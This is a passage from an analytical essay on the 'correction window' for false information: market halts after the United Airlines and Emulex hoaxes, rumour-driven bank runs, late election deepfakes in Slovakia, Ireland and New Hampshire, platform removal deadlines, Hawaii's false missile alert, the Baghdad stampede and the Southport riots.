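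### Halts, price bands and cancelled trades

A trading halt gives a correction time to reach people before they can trade again. This worked fairly well for United, where the halt lasted over 80 minutes and the shares reopened only 5% below their price before the summary went out. The halt didn't help anyone who had sold in the ten minutes before it began.

American exchanges introduced automatic price bands after a sudden crash in May 2010. The bands stop a share from trading too far above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5% during most of the day. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes.

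With such bands, United's shares could not have fallen from $11.85 to $3.00 in a few minutes. Even a 10% band would have blocked trades below about $10.67 at first. But a five-minute pause starting at 10:57 would have ended at 11:02, 14 minutes before United's denial. Exchanges would have needed to extend the pause or impose several more to keep people from selling on the false story.

Price bands are less useful when a false claim moves a whole market more gradually. On 7 April 2025 the S&P 500 gained 5% to 6% in ten minutes on a false claim about tariffs. A share that rises steadily by 1% a minute is only about 2.5% above its average price for the previous five minutes, so it never reaches a 5% limit. A separate rule halts the whole stock market if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, with further thresholds at 13% and 20%, but it applies only to falls and so could not have stopped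 the rally.

Exchanges can also cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning those with an obvious error in the trade itself, such as a misplaced decimal point or the wrong share. A sale that someone intended to make at the market price does not qualify, even if the seller was wrong about the news. Nasdaq reviewed the United trades made between 10:55 and 11:08 and let them all stand, with no right of appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United's shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008). The CBOE Stock Exchange reversed a single trade at one cent, ABC7 New York reported. After the Emulex hoax, Nasdaq said that SEC rules prevented it from cancelling trades made before the halt, according to CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000).

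Cancelling trades caused by false news would take shares away from buyers who had done nothing wrong and might already have resold them. It would also let people act on unchecked news without bearing the risk, because they would keep their profit if the news was true and get their shares back if it was false. Traders would have even less reason to check the news, so false headlines could move prices more. Still, refusing to cancel these trades seems harsh, especially to people whose stop orders sold automatically.

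Sellers can still sue whoever spread the false story. In ABA Journal's *Will Misdated Report About United Airlines Bring Legal Consequences?* (2008), a legal expert predicted such lawsuits over the United report. Lawsuits help sellers much less than a timely correction would, because sellers have to prove that someone was at fault, and the people who gained from the trades usually didn't cause the error.

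### Are shocks harmless if prices recover?

These episodes may do less harm than headlines about lost trillions suggest. Most shareholders do not trade during the few minutes when the price is wrong, and they lose nothing if it recovers. Those who do sell too cheaply lose exactly what the buyers gain. In *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (2011), a summary of their United study, Carvalho, Klagge and Moench wrote that a week's delay is long for a share price but probably too short to affect how companies invest.

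The amount that sellers lose to buyers is much smaller than the fall in market value. Emulex's market value fell by as much as $2.2 billion, but investors lost $110 million, or 5% of that. More than 15 million United shares traded within minutes, according to PBS NewsHour. If they sold for an average of $4 less than they were worth after the denial, sellers lost about $60 million to buyers, while United's market value fell by $1.2 billion. The $4 is a guess, but the total is likely to be in the tens of millions.

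Such transfers are still serious for the people who lose, even though gains and losses add up to zero. They tend to favour people who can trade fastest or who know that the news is false, at the expense of those with automatic orders or slower information. A forger knows that the news is false and can use the profits from trading on it to pay for another attempt.

False news may also affect investors' beliefs after it is corrected. *Story-telling animals* (Klement, 2026) describes an experiment in which investors heard that an analyst had raised the target price for a company, then learned that the analyst had meant a different company. The claim alone had no lasting effect, but when it came with a short story about the company's excellent managers, investors remained more optimistic about the wrong company even after the correction. This continued influence effect could delay a full recovery,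 although it is unclear how much it affects prices when professional investors are trading.

Repeated false or unreliable statements can make traders ignore a source. Davis and Geman (2026), in *Why oil markets are ignoring Trump's "truths"*, compared the average oil price in the five minutes before each of Trump's social media posts mentioning Iran with the average in the five minutes after, and reported that the price changes had been shrinking. If traders are learning to ignore unreliable posts, false ones will do less damage, but traders will also react more slowly to true ones.

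Price shocks caused by false news are therefore mostly harmless to long-term shareholders but often costly to people who trade during them. This holds only if the false report leaves the business itself intact. An airline can keep flying while its shares trade at $3 for a few minutes, but a bank can fail if too many customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

### When withdrawals make a rumour true

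Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit, so even a sound bank cannot repay everyone at once. Suppose a bank owes depositors £100 million. It has £15 million in cash and £90 million in loans and bonds, which is enough to repay everyone eventually. But if it has to sell the loans and bonds quickly, it gets only 80p per pound of their value.

A false rumour that the bank is failing now causes customers to withdraw £35 million. The bank pays out its £15 million in cash and sells assets worth £25 million to raise the other £20 million. It has £65 million in assets left and still owes depositors £65 million. If customers withdraw any more, it will owe more than it owns, so the rumour has become true.

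Once withdrawals have made a rumour about a bank true, denying it no longer helps, because the denial would be false. Even customers who don't believe the rumour have a reason to withdraw early, since those who wait may find nothing left. A correction therefore has to persuade people that other customers will stay, which is harder than persuading them that the original claim was false.

Customers can now withdraw enough money to make a bank fail within a day or two. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank in California announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, another large American bank, took about ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion before it failed.

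Silicon Valley Bank's losses were real, so its failure shows how quickly customers can withdraw money, but not that a false rumour can bring down a sound bank. The bank was also unusually vulnerable to a run, because most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance and many belonged to technology companies whose founders and investors knew one another. A bank with mostly insured household deposits would probably lose them more slowly. Even so, a correction that took 15 hours, like a typical Community Note in 2024, could have come after most of the first day's withdrawals.

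A false rumour can start a bank run without causing the bank to fail. In May 2019, WhatsApp messages wrongly claimed that Britain's Metro Bank was about to collapse, and customers queued at some London branches to empty their accounts and safe deposit boxes. The bank denied the rumour and survived. It had disclosed a serious accounting error earlier that year, which probably made the messages easier to believe.

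AI makes it cheaper to produce and spread false news. In 2025 Say No to Disinfo, a British research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm, showed AI-made rumours about banks to 500 British bank customers. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% somewhat likely. The two firms estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits.

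These figures probably overstate the danger by a wide margin. People who say they would move their money may not do it, particularly if moving it takes effort or deposit insurance already covers their savings. Participants saw the rumours directly, while real customers might ignore them or see the bank's denial first. The £1 million estimate combines these stated intentions with assumptions about how many people each advertisement would reach and how much money they have. Still, a run can happen even if most customers don't believe the rumour. In the example above, the bank is in danger once customers withdraw just over a third of its deposits, and a few large depositors could withdraw that much on their own.

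## Fabrications just before a vote

A correction can prevent electoral harm only if it reaches people before they vote, because a voter cannot take back a ballot. By contrast, someone who sells shares because of a false story can buy them back later, usually at a loss. Ballots are also secret, so nobody can find and remove the votes cast because of a false story. The only remedy is to hold the vote again, which usually takes a court order.

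### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote, ahead of Elena Lasconi with 19%. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, newly declassified intelligence reports described coordinated manipulation of social media and illegal financing in support of Georgescu. On 6 December the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) unanimously annulled the entire election. The run-off was two days away, and Romanians abroad had already begun voting in it.

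Romania's annulled presidential election is the best recent example of what it takes to undo a vote, although the court's grounds for annulling it did not include a fake recording. The final round of the new election took place on 18 May 2025, almost six months after the original first round. The government budgeted 1.186 billion lei (a little under €240 million) for the new election, according to Niculescu's *The government has approved a budget of over 1.186 billion lei*. Opponents of the annulment filed more than 200 court requests against it. One appeal court suspended the annulment ten days before the new vote, and a higher court reversed that decision the next day, according to *Romania, Repeat Presidential Election, 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025) by ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

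Voters did not get the same choice in the new election either, because election officials barred Georgescu and one other would-be candidate. ODIHR criticised the officials for relying on earlier court rulings instead of clear legal provisions.

Even Lasconi, who might have gained from Georgescu's removal, called the annulment "illegal, immoral", according to PBS's *Top court annuls Romania's first round of presidential voting*. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called it "extreme and deeply concerning" and noted that the same court had declined to annul the vote four days earlier. Simina Tănăsescu, a judge on the court, said in Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* that the court could not have established the violation sooner. Romanian observers quoted in EPDE's *Romania* complained that nobody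 had explained the decision to voters properly.

A court would find it even harder to justify a rerun over a fake recording. The *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets out when annulment is acceptable. It was issued by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law and did not rule on the Romanian decision. In the commission's view, requiring a court to prove that irregularities changed the result would set too high a standard, but the irregularities must raise genuine and objective doubts about the result. Annulment must also do less harm than letting the flawed result stand.

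If officials lose 5,000 ballots in a race decided by 300 votes, the result is clearly in doubt. There is no comparable count of the votes changed by a fabricated recording. The Venice Commission accepts that serious campaign violations can justify annulling an election even without such a count, but it wants judges to explain their evidence openly and not to rely on classified intelligence alone.

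If elections were easier to annul, a candidate who expected to lose could secretly circulate a crude fake attacking himself and then demand a rerun. Courts therefore have good reason to keep the threshold for annulment high, so a correction after polling day will almost never change who holds office.

### Four late releases

The best-known fabrication released just before a vote is a Slovak recording from 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, appeared to discuss election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reconstructs how the recording spread on 28 September, two days before the vote.

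Someone created the video file after 10:00 that day. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, shared it on the messaging app Telegram. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook at about 15:00, where it reached a much larger audience. Police warned the public about AI-made recordings roughly an hour later. A fact-checker at the news agency AFP began work at 15:45. He knew of no reliable tool for detecting AI-made audio, so he consulted several experts and published shortly before 22:00. By then the correction window had lasted about ten hours, and polls would open in about 33. Facebook labelled the recording as false the same day.

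*EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election disinformation* (Culloty, 2025) describes a fake news bulletin from Ireland's presidential election. Late on Tuesday 21 October 2025, after a televised debate, an account called RTÉ News AI posted a video styled after the national broadcaster's evening news. In it, an imitation of the candidate Catherine Connolly announced her withdrawal, and an imitation correspondent said that Friday's election was cancelled and that her rival Heather Humphreys would win automatically.

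The video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours, and Meta, Facebook's owner, removed the account after a newspaper contacted the company. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reported almost 30,000 views. The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* reported more than 160,000. The Irish Post reported nearly 200,000 for "these videos", so the higher figures may include several videos or copies. Connolly publicly denied the story on Wednesday, nearly two days before polls opened.

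The fake withdrawal may have been easier to believe because a third candidate, Jim Gavin, really had stopped campaigning on 5 October. His name stayed on the ballot, and he received 7% of the vote, according to ODIHR's *Ireland, Presidential Election, 24 October 2025* (2026). Connolly won with 63%. An opinion poll published before the fake had given her 38%, Humphreys 20% and Gavin 5%, with many people undecided. Connolly's share among people who named one of the three was 60%, so there is no sign that the video hurt her.

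On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received automated phone calls. An AI imitation of President Biden's voice told Democrats to save their vote for November, although they could vote in both elections. The state attorney general said on Monday that the message appeared to be artificial and told voters to ignore it. Biden won on Tuesday with about 64% of the vote, even though supporters had to write in his name.

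The French case involved hacking as well as possible fabrication. On the evening of Friday 5 May 2017, less than two days before the presidential run-off, anonymous users released a large collection of emails and documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Most of the material seems to have been genuine, but the campaign said that the leakers had mixed in forgeries. It issued the warning at 23:56, four minutes before the legal ban on campaigning began (Jeangène Vilmer, *The "Macron Leaks" Operation*, 2019). Macron won with 66%, a few points more than in the final polls.

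| Case | Kind of material | First specific denial or correction | Time left before polls opened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, 2017 | Hacked documents, with alleged forgeries | Same evening | About 32 hours | Target won with 66% |
| Slovakia, 2023 | Fabricated recording | Same day | At least 33 hours | Target's party came second |
| New Hampshire, 2024 | Fabricated voice in telephone calls | Next day | Less than a day | Target won with about 64% |
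| Ireland, 2025 | Fabricated news bulletin | Next day | Nearly two days | Target won with 63% |

Corrections of all four appeared before the polls opened, much faster than the median of four days for professional fact-checks of rumours around the 2022 American midterms. The targets were national figures with press offices, and journalists were watching closely. A fabrication about a local council candidate might get no fact-check at all, and would then be missing from a list like this one. Famous cases therefore probably make corrections look faster than they usually are.

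In these four cases, the larger uncertainty is how many of the people who saw or heard the fabrication also learned that it was false. Marček still had the Slovak recording on his profile almost six weeks after the election, and copies remained on Telegram.

### Did the recording decide the Slovak election?

Šimečka's party lost to Smer, the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Some commentators called the election the first to be swung by a deepfake. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that this explanation ignores much better-established causes.

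Fico's message already had a large audience. Most Slovaks felt a cultural tie to Russia, and the cost of the war had made many tired of supporting Ukraine. Pro-Kremlin websites had spread their version of events for more than a decade. After years of political infighting that ended in the government's collapse, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government. De Nadal and Jančárik think the recording found "fertile ground", especially since more than half the population already believed stories about election manipulation, and they do not rule out that it had an effect.

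People who already believed that liberal politicians rigged elections were the most ready to accept the recording, but probably few of them planned to vote for Progressive Slovakia. This makes a large effect less likely, because to change the result, the recording had to persuade people who liked Šimečka or were undecided.

The main evidence for a swing was that Šimečka's party led in exit polls and then lost. De Nadal and Jančárik say this happened because distrustful Fico supporters were reluctant to talk to pollsters. In any case, exit polls question people who have just voted, so any votes that the recording changed should already be in the figures. A gap between the polls and the count therefore suggests that the polls were wrong, not that voters changed their minds.

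The vote margin and view counts also make it unlikely that the recording decided who came first. Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead. Each voter who switches directly from one party to the other changes the gap by two, so about 74,000 people would have had to switch because of the recording. AFP's fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000 views and mentioned another 30,000 from one Instagram post. Some people must have watched it more than once, and many viewers were never going to vote for Šimečka. The count leaves out chain emails and conversations, so the true audience was larger, but an implausibly high share of it would still have had to switch. Nobody can rule out a shift of one or two parliamentary seats, which would have taken far fewer votes.

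### How much late persuasion changes votes

Field experiments on campaigning give two relevant findings, and they point in different directions for a forger choosing a release date.

Persuasion often fades within days. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, the Texas governor's 2006 re-election campaign let Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomly decide when its advertisements started in different television markets, and how many ran. They interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. Heavy advertising raised the governor's support by several percentage points, but most of the gain had disappeared a week later. In the reputation experiments described earlier, the harm from some political deepfakes also faded within about five days. A fake that works in the same way would sway more votes if released in the last few days before an election.

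But voters are also hard to persuade in the last few days. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments on American campaigns with nine of their own, covering methods such as home visits, telephone calls and mail. Their best estimate was that such contact had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. When campaigns contacted people months ahead, researchers who measured the effect immediately found some persuasion, but it faded before election day.

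A likely reason is that by the end of a general election campaign, most people know the candidates and prefer a party, so one more message adds little. The Texas experiment, by contrast, took place early in a campaign, when opinions were less settled. Voters in primaries and referendums are also less protected, because they cannot simply follow their party.

None of these experiments tested a fabricated scandal, and nobody could ethically run such a test in a real election. A convincing recording of a candidate planning a crime is more surprising than a leaflet, so its effect could be much larger than the average, but it would need to be quite large to matter. Suppose that one candidate leads by half a percentage point and 5% of voters see a fake about that candidate. To erase the lead, a quarter of a percent of all voters must switch to the opponent, or one in 20 of those who saw the fake.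 That could happen in a very close race, but the average campaign message sways a much smaller share of the people who see it.

### Misleading people about how, when or whether to vote

A fabrication can lose a candidate votes without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates if supporters believe that the polling station has moved, that the vote is tomorrow, or that their candidate has dropped out. Misleading voters this way just before a vote is easier than changing their opinions, because a voter may have a firm view about the president and only a vague idea of where the polling station is. The voter also has no political reason to resist the false information, particularly if it seems to come from their own side. The Irish bulletin and the New Hampshire calls both worked this way.

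On election day in May 2011, before AI voices were available, automated calls falsely told thousands of people in Guelph, Ontario, that their polling station had moved. There was almost no time to correct this, and someone who went to the wrong address at seven in the evening might not have reached the right one before it closed. In 2013 a federal judge found that telephone fraud had also occurred elsewhere in Canada, but refused to annul the results in six districts because there was no proof that the fraud had changed them. A lie about where to vote is simpler than one meant to persuade voters, but its effect on a result is about as hard to prove in court.

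The people who reacted to such a lie can sometimes be counted. In the week before the 2016 American election, Douglass Mackey posted images on Twitter telling supporters of Hillary Clinton that they could vote by text message. People texted the number shown from at least 4,900 telephone numbers. Some may have done so out of curiosity or also voted properly, so this figure doesn't measure lost votes. A jury convicted Mackey in 2023 of conspiring against voters' rights, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 for lack of evidence that he had joined a conspiracy.

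AI chatbots can also give voters false information when nobody intends to deceive. A chatbot might give the registration deadline from a previous election. Many voters will check with an official source, but a wrong answer in a private conversation is harder to correct than a false post, because no other user sees it and can add a note or alert election officials. If the company fixes the error the next day, later users get a better answer, but the person who received the wrong deadline may not find out until it is too late to register.

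Election officials can deny a false claim about voting within minutes of hearing it, because they already know the date, the opening hours and who is on the ballot. AFP needed six hours for the Slovak recording because it had to investigate what two people had or hadn't said. Once officials know about a false claim, their main task is to get the correct information to the affected voters, for example by calling the telephone numbers that received the false claim.

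### Removal deadlines

Several countries have tried to shorten the correction window by making platforms remove false material within hours. Brazil has gone furthest. Ten days before the 2022 presidential run-off, its electoral court gave platforms two hours to remove material it had found false and harmful to the election. The limit fell to one hour from the day before the vote. In 2024 the court banned deepfakes in campaigns. For the October 2026 general election, it also banned publishing new AI-made material showing candidates or other public figures, even if labelled, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it.

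Since February 2026, platforms in India have had to remove unlawful material within three hours of a court order or government notice, down from 36 hours. The election commission had already told political parties in 2024 to remove deepfakes from their own accounts within three hours of learning about them.

These deadlines usually run from an order or notice, but the correction window starts when the false claim appears. In Slovakia, almost ten hours passed between the first public post and AFP's finding. If the authorities had waited for that finding and then given Facebook three hours, the recording could have stayed up until about one in the morning. The Irish video spread overnight, and a short deadline would have helped only if somebody had noticed and reported it sooner.

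Meta had an earlier chance to act in the Irish case. Previous fakes from the same account had stayed online for days, according to The Irish Post. If Meta had closed the account over those, the forgers would at least have needed a new one, though they might have set it up quickly. In RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission compared tackling deepfakes to the fairground game because they can appear anywhere online. Similar videos were still on YouTube on the Wednesday morning, RTÉ reported.

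Around Ireland's presidential election, the monitoring group EDMO Ireland reported 177 posts and accounts to platforms through a voluntary system for urgent cases. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) found that TikTok responded in six hours on average, Meta in eight and LinkedIn in about 20. But the platforms often responded by refusing to act. They acted on about half of all the reports, and on only 13 of the 85 about election disinformation.

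They did act on all 49 reports of illegal material, mostly photographs of ballots, which Irish law forbids people to share before polls close. A moderator can recognise a photograph of a ballot in seconds, but needs to know Irish law to judge a claim about the fairness of the nomination process. Clear rules therefore seem to matter at least as much as short deadlines. ODIHR noted that Ireland's own rules on election disinformation were not yet in force, so the Electoral Commission relied on voluntary cooperation.

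Brazil's 72-hour ban is an attempt at a clear rule. It would have covered the Slovak, Irish and New Hampshire fakes, which all appeared within 72 hours of the vote. Moderators don't have to work out whether a candidate really said something, only whether the material is new and AI-made. That can still be difficult, as AFP found with the Slovak audio. The ban also covers harmless jokes and openly labelled campaign videos.

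### The free-speech objection

The harm from wrongly removing a genuine recording just before a vote is as irreversible as the harm from correcting a fake too late. Suppose a genuine recording of a candidate taking a bribe appears two days before an election, and the candidate says it is fake. A platform with one hour to decide will probably remove it, particularly if it faces heavy fines for leaving up a fake and none for removing something real. Experts may authenticate the recording only after people have voted without it. With short deadlines, platforms leave up fewer fakes but remove more genuine recordings, and whether this reduces errors overall depends on how often recordings that appear so late are real.

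Critics also worry about who decides what is false. Brazil's prosecutor general challenged the 2022 rules as censorship and said the electoral court had exceeded its powers. The Supreme Court upheld the rules within days. Indian courts have given mixed rulings on related powers. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a planned government unit that would have identified false statements about the government's own work. A year later the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to an official system for sending removal notices.

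American courts have been much less willing to accept such laws. California had required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. A federal judge struck this down in August 2025 because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The same judge ruled that a second California law, which restricted the distribution of such material in the 120 days before an election, violated free speech, and struck it down too. One of the challengers had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video. The judge's main objection was that the state could answer false speech with true speech instead of banning it.

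That answer is good when a reply has time to spread, and much weaker on the night before a vote. But a 120-day ban also covers months when a reply would work well. A rule limited to the last few days would fit the problem better, though an American court might still strike it down.

American law allows more regulation of false claims about voting itself. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Enforcing such rules takes little political judgment, since a statement that the election is on Wednesday is either right or wrong. In February 2024, weeks after the New Hampshire calls, federal regulators ruled that existing limits on automated calls cover AI-made voices. They later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire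 calls, $6 million. A jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Such fines may deter future callers, but they come months or years too late to help the voters who received the calls.

### Silence periods

Many countries forbid campaigning, or media coverage of it, just before a vote. France's ban starts at midnight before the final weekend, and those in Slovakia and India last about 48 hours. The bans are meant to give voters time to think and to prevent accusations made too late to be answered.

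A silence period can block corrections more effectively than it blocks false claims. Broadcasters and newspapers follow the rules because they can be identified and could lose their licences, while anonymous accounts often ignore them. De Nadal and Jančárik think that the silence period in Slovakia amplified the recording's impact, because it restricted the traditional media while the clip spread online. The police and AFP still published warnings during this period, but a correction on an evening television bulletin would have reached many people who never read fact-checks.

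In France, the same kind of rule probably helped the target. Macron's campaign got its warning out just before the silence period began, and the official campaign watchdog asked the media not to republish the leaked documents. Most outlets held back, so the leak got little mainstream coverage before the vote. If the campaign had needed another ten minutes to write its statement, the rule could have prevented it from replying at all.

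The US Supreme Court considered this problem in *Mills v. Alabama* (1966). Alabama had prosecuted a newspaper editor for publishing an editorial on election day, and defended its law as a protection against last-minute accusations. The court replied that people could still make such accusations the day before, but that the law made it a crime to answer them on election day, when an answer was most needed. A silence period that exempts factual corrections by election officials, news organisations and the person attacked would avoid most of this problem. Campaigns would try to pass off ordinary attacks as corrections, so the exemption would have to be narrow, perhaps limited to stating that a particular recording or document is false and giving the evidence.

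## False alarms and fabrications in emergencies and military crises

People warned of a missile or a suicide bomber have to act before they can check the warning, and no correction can reverse a death. The authorities who know the truth may be overloaded by the emergency, or the law may forbid them to publish it. Waiting for confirmation is usually the wrong choice anyway, because an hour in a basement is a small harm compared with a death. Taking shelter is justified when the probability of a real attack exceeds C/(C + L), where C is the harm of sheltering needlessly and L is the harm of not sheltering from a real attack, and this threshold is very low. A convincing false warning will therefore lead many sensible people to act within minutes.

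### Hawaii's false missile alert

At 8:07 on Saturday 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent an alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state, telling people to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile. The message ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". No missile was coming, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same systems.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated, and Wiley (2018) presented its preliminary findings in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill at the change of shift by calling the warning officers, pretending to be from the US military's Pacific Command, and playing a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but wrongly included the sentence "this is not a drill".

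One officer reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise". The officer chose the live alert from a menu that also listed the tests, then clicked "yes" on a confirmation prompt that was the same for both. The alert therefore appears to have been an honest mistake. Wiley could not interview the officer, but the FCC's final report accepted that the officer believed the attack was real, as Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) note in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*.

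| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert is live |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency stops retransmission, which neither recalls the alert nor sends an all-clear |
| 8:13–8:26 | Staff contact counties and broadcasters while calls from the public jam the agency's lines |
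| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
| 8:24 | The governor, who did not know his Twitter password, shares the post |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems |
| 8:30 | They call FEMA, the federal emergency agency |
| 8:31 | An official starts to create the correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends it |

The agency knew within two minutes that the alert was false, so detecting the error accounted for very little of the delay. Another 18 minutes passed before staff met to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems, and creating and sending it took 14 minutes. Nobody had planned for a false alert, so staff had no procedure to follow and no message ready to send.

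Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, blame the late correction on officials' belief that they needed federal approval to cancel the alert. That belief may have delayed the decision to send a correction, but the discussion with FEMA took only 45 seconds once somebody answered. The lack of a correction template probably mattered more, because the agency was already using the alert software at 8:12 and with a template could presumably have sent the correction then. Three days after the Hawaii alert, the Japanese broadcaster NHK sent a false alert about a North Korean missile through its app and website, and corrected it in about five minutes.

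Even a correction within five minutes would have come too late to stop many people from acting. Gissing and Avci collected media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning, and 136 of them described acting to protect themselves or others. Most often they looked for shelter in the building they were in, but some packed emergency supplies or left a building to find a safer one. About 64 seem not to have tried to verify the alert. Journalists tend to interview people with dramatic stories, so the share of all recipients who acted may have been lower.

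The people who did check had little information. They looked at social media and news websites, turned on the television, called friends or listened for sirens. Four of the 207 took no action because they had heard no siren, which was good reasoning because sirens were a separate source of evidence. But a missile would have arrived in about 12 to 15 minutes, and the agency's first public denial came after 13 minutes. Anyone who waited for the denial would have had almost no time left to find shelter if the attack had been real.

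Some people learned of the mistake from social media before the official correction reached them. The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* describes a survey by Sarah DeYoung in which 16% of respondents had seen and shared a post by Tulsi Gabbard, then a congresswoman from Hawaii, saying that the alert was a mistake.

Fear also outlasted the correction. In a study of 1.2 million tweets from 14,830 people in Hawaii, described by UC Irvine (2019), expressions of anxiety rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the all-clear and remained high for at least two days in some people. Some did not know whether to believe the corrective tweets, understandably, since the warning had come through an official emergency system and the denial through Twitter. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *'Death was not in the agenda for the day'*, also found accounts of lingering symptoms associated with traumatic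 stress. Tweets and survey answers can't establish how many people suffered lasting harm, but even a correction that everyone believed could not have undone the fear people felt during the 38-minute alert.

The delay may also have damaged trust in later warnings. Murthy and colleagues compared 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Mistrust of the authorities was a theme only in the later tweets, along with anger at how long the correction had taken. Some people asked how they could believe the next alert.

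### The Baghdad bridge stampede

On 31 August 2005, a rumour of a suicide bomber set off a crush among Shia pilgrims on the A'imma bridge in Baghdad. The International Committee of the Red Cross report *Iraq* (2005) put the death toll at more than 800, and later counts reached 965. Some suffocated or were trampled, and others fell into the Tigris when the railings broke. Most of the victims were women and children.

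The rumour was plausible because mortars had hit the shrine, about a mile away, earlier that day. According to Michigan Public (2005), security checkpoints had slowed the pilgrims down and packed them shoulder to shoulder before the rumour of a bomber began. Some people were already coming back from the shrine, so when the rumour spread, crowds surged towards each other.

Nobody on the bridge could check the claim that there was a bomber, and even someone who knew it was false could have been crushed by people who believed it. A correction had to reach enough of the crowd to stop the surge, probably by loudspeaker and within a minute or so. People packed too tightly to expand their chests can die within minutes, and those at the back may keep pushing because they cannot see what is happening in front.

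It is unclear whether anyone invented the rumour. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iraq buries stampede dead as politicians point fingers* reported that Iraq's interior minister blamed a terrorist for spreading it, but the defence minister denied that the disaster had anything to do with sectarian tensions. The newspaper's *Panic of war sparks human tragedy in Iraq* described survivors who had heard people shout about a bomber and others who thought somebody had released poison gas.

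Faster correction is a poor remedy for this kind of disaster. The organisers could have made any rumour, true or false, less dangerous by keeping the crowd less dense or separating people walking in opposite directions. They could have arranged either measure days earlier, without knowing what the rumour would be.

### Southport and the limits of a denial

On 29 July 2024, an attacker murdered three young girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, social media users were claiming that he was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". The attacker was actually a 17-year-old born in Cardiff. Some of those who repeated the false name may have believed it.

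Serena Kennedy, the chief constable of Merseyside Police, described the following days in the Home Affairs Committee's *Summer 2024 disorder* (2025), a record of evidence given to Parliament. Her account, combined with other public records, gives this order of events:

| Date | What the authorities published | Disorder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 July, evening | The suspect is originally from Cardiff; a few hours later, he was born there | None yet |
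| 30 July | The name on social media is wrong | At 19:40 about 70 people head for Southport's mosque; violence starts within seven minutes of their arrival |
| 31 July | Charges, announced at about midnight | Riots in other places, and 111 arrests after a protest in Whitehall |
| 1 August | A judge allows the media to name the suspect | Further unrest |
| 3–4 August | The true name and birthplace are now public | Riots in many towns, including an attack on a hotel housing asylum seekers near Rotherham |

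A late correction cannot explain the worst riots, which came several days after the police had denied the false name and two days after the real one became public. It is less clear whether one explains the riot at the mosque. The police had announced the suspect's birthplace almost a day before, which should have cast doubt on the claim that he was an asylum seeker, but they did not reject the false name until the day of the riot. By then, millions of people had seen a post containing it, The Independent reported.

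The police had left part of the false claim uncorrected, so a failure to accept the truth does not fully explain the later riots. Someone could accept that the suspect had a different name and came from Cardiff but still think he was a Muslim. Kennedy wanted to address his religion when the charges were announced. The local office of the Crown Prosecution Service, which handles prosecutions in England and Wales, objected during a 90-minute discussion that this could harm the trial. At 23:30 the national office emailed that the police could publish the information, but Kennedy's team was already downstairs preparing for the press conference and did not see the message.

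The law restricts what police can say for good reason. A trial can collapse if publicity prejudices the jury, and that harm is also hard to reverse. English law also normally restricts the naming of defendants under 18. But police silence does harm too when millions of people are guessing, and the Home Affairs Committee later concluded that the lack of information had left room for misinformation to grow.

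When the committee asked Kennedy whether more information would have prevented the riots, she said she could not answer. People attacked mosques and hotels whose occupants had no connection to the murders, so even rioters who believed the false claim had other reasons for choosing those targets. Many continued rioting after the suspect's identity was known.

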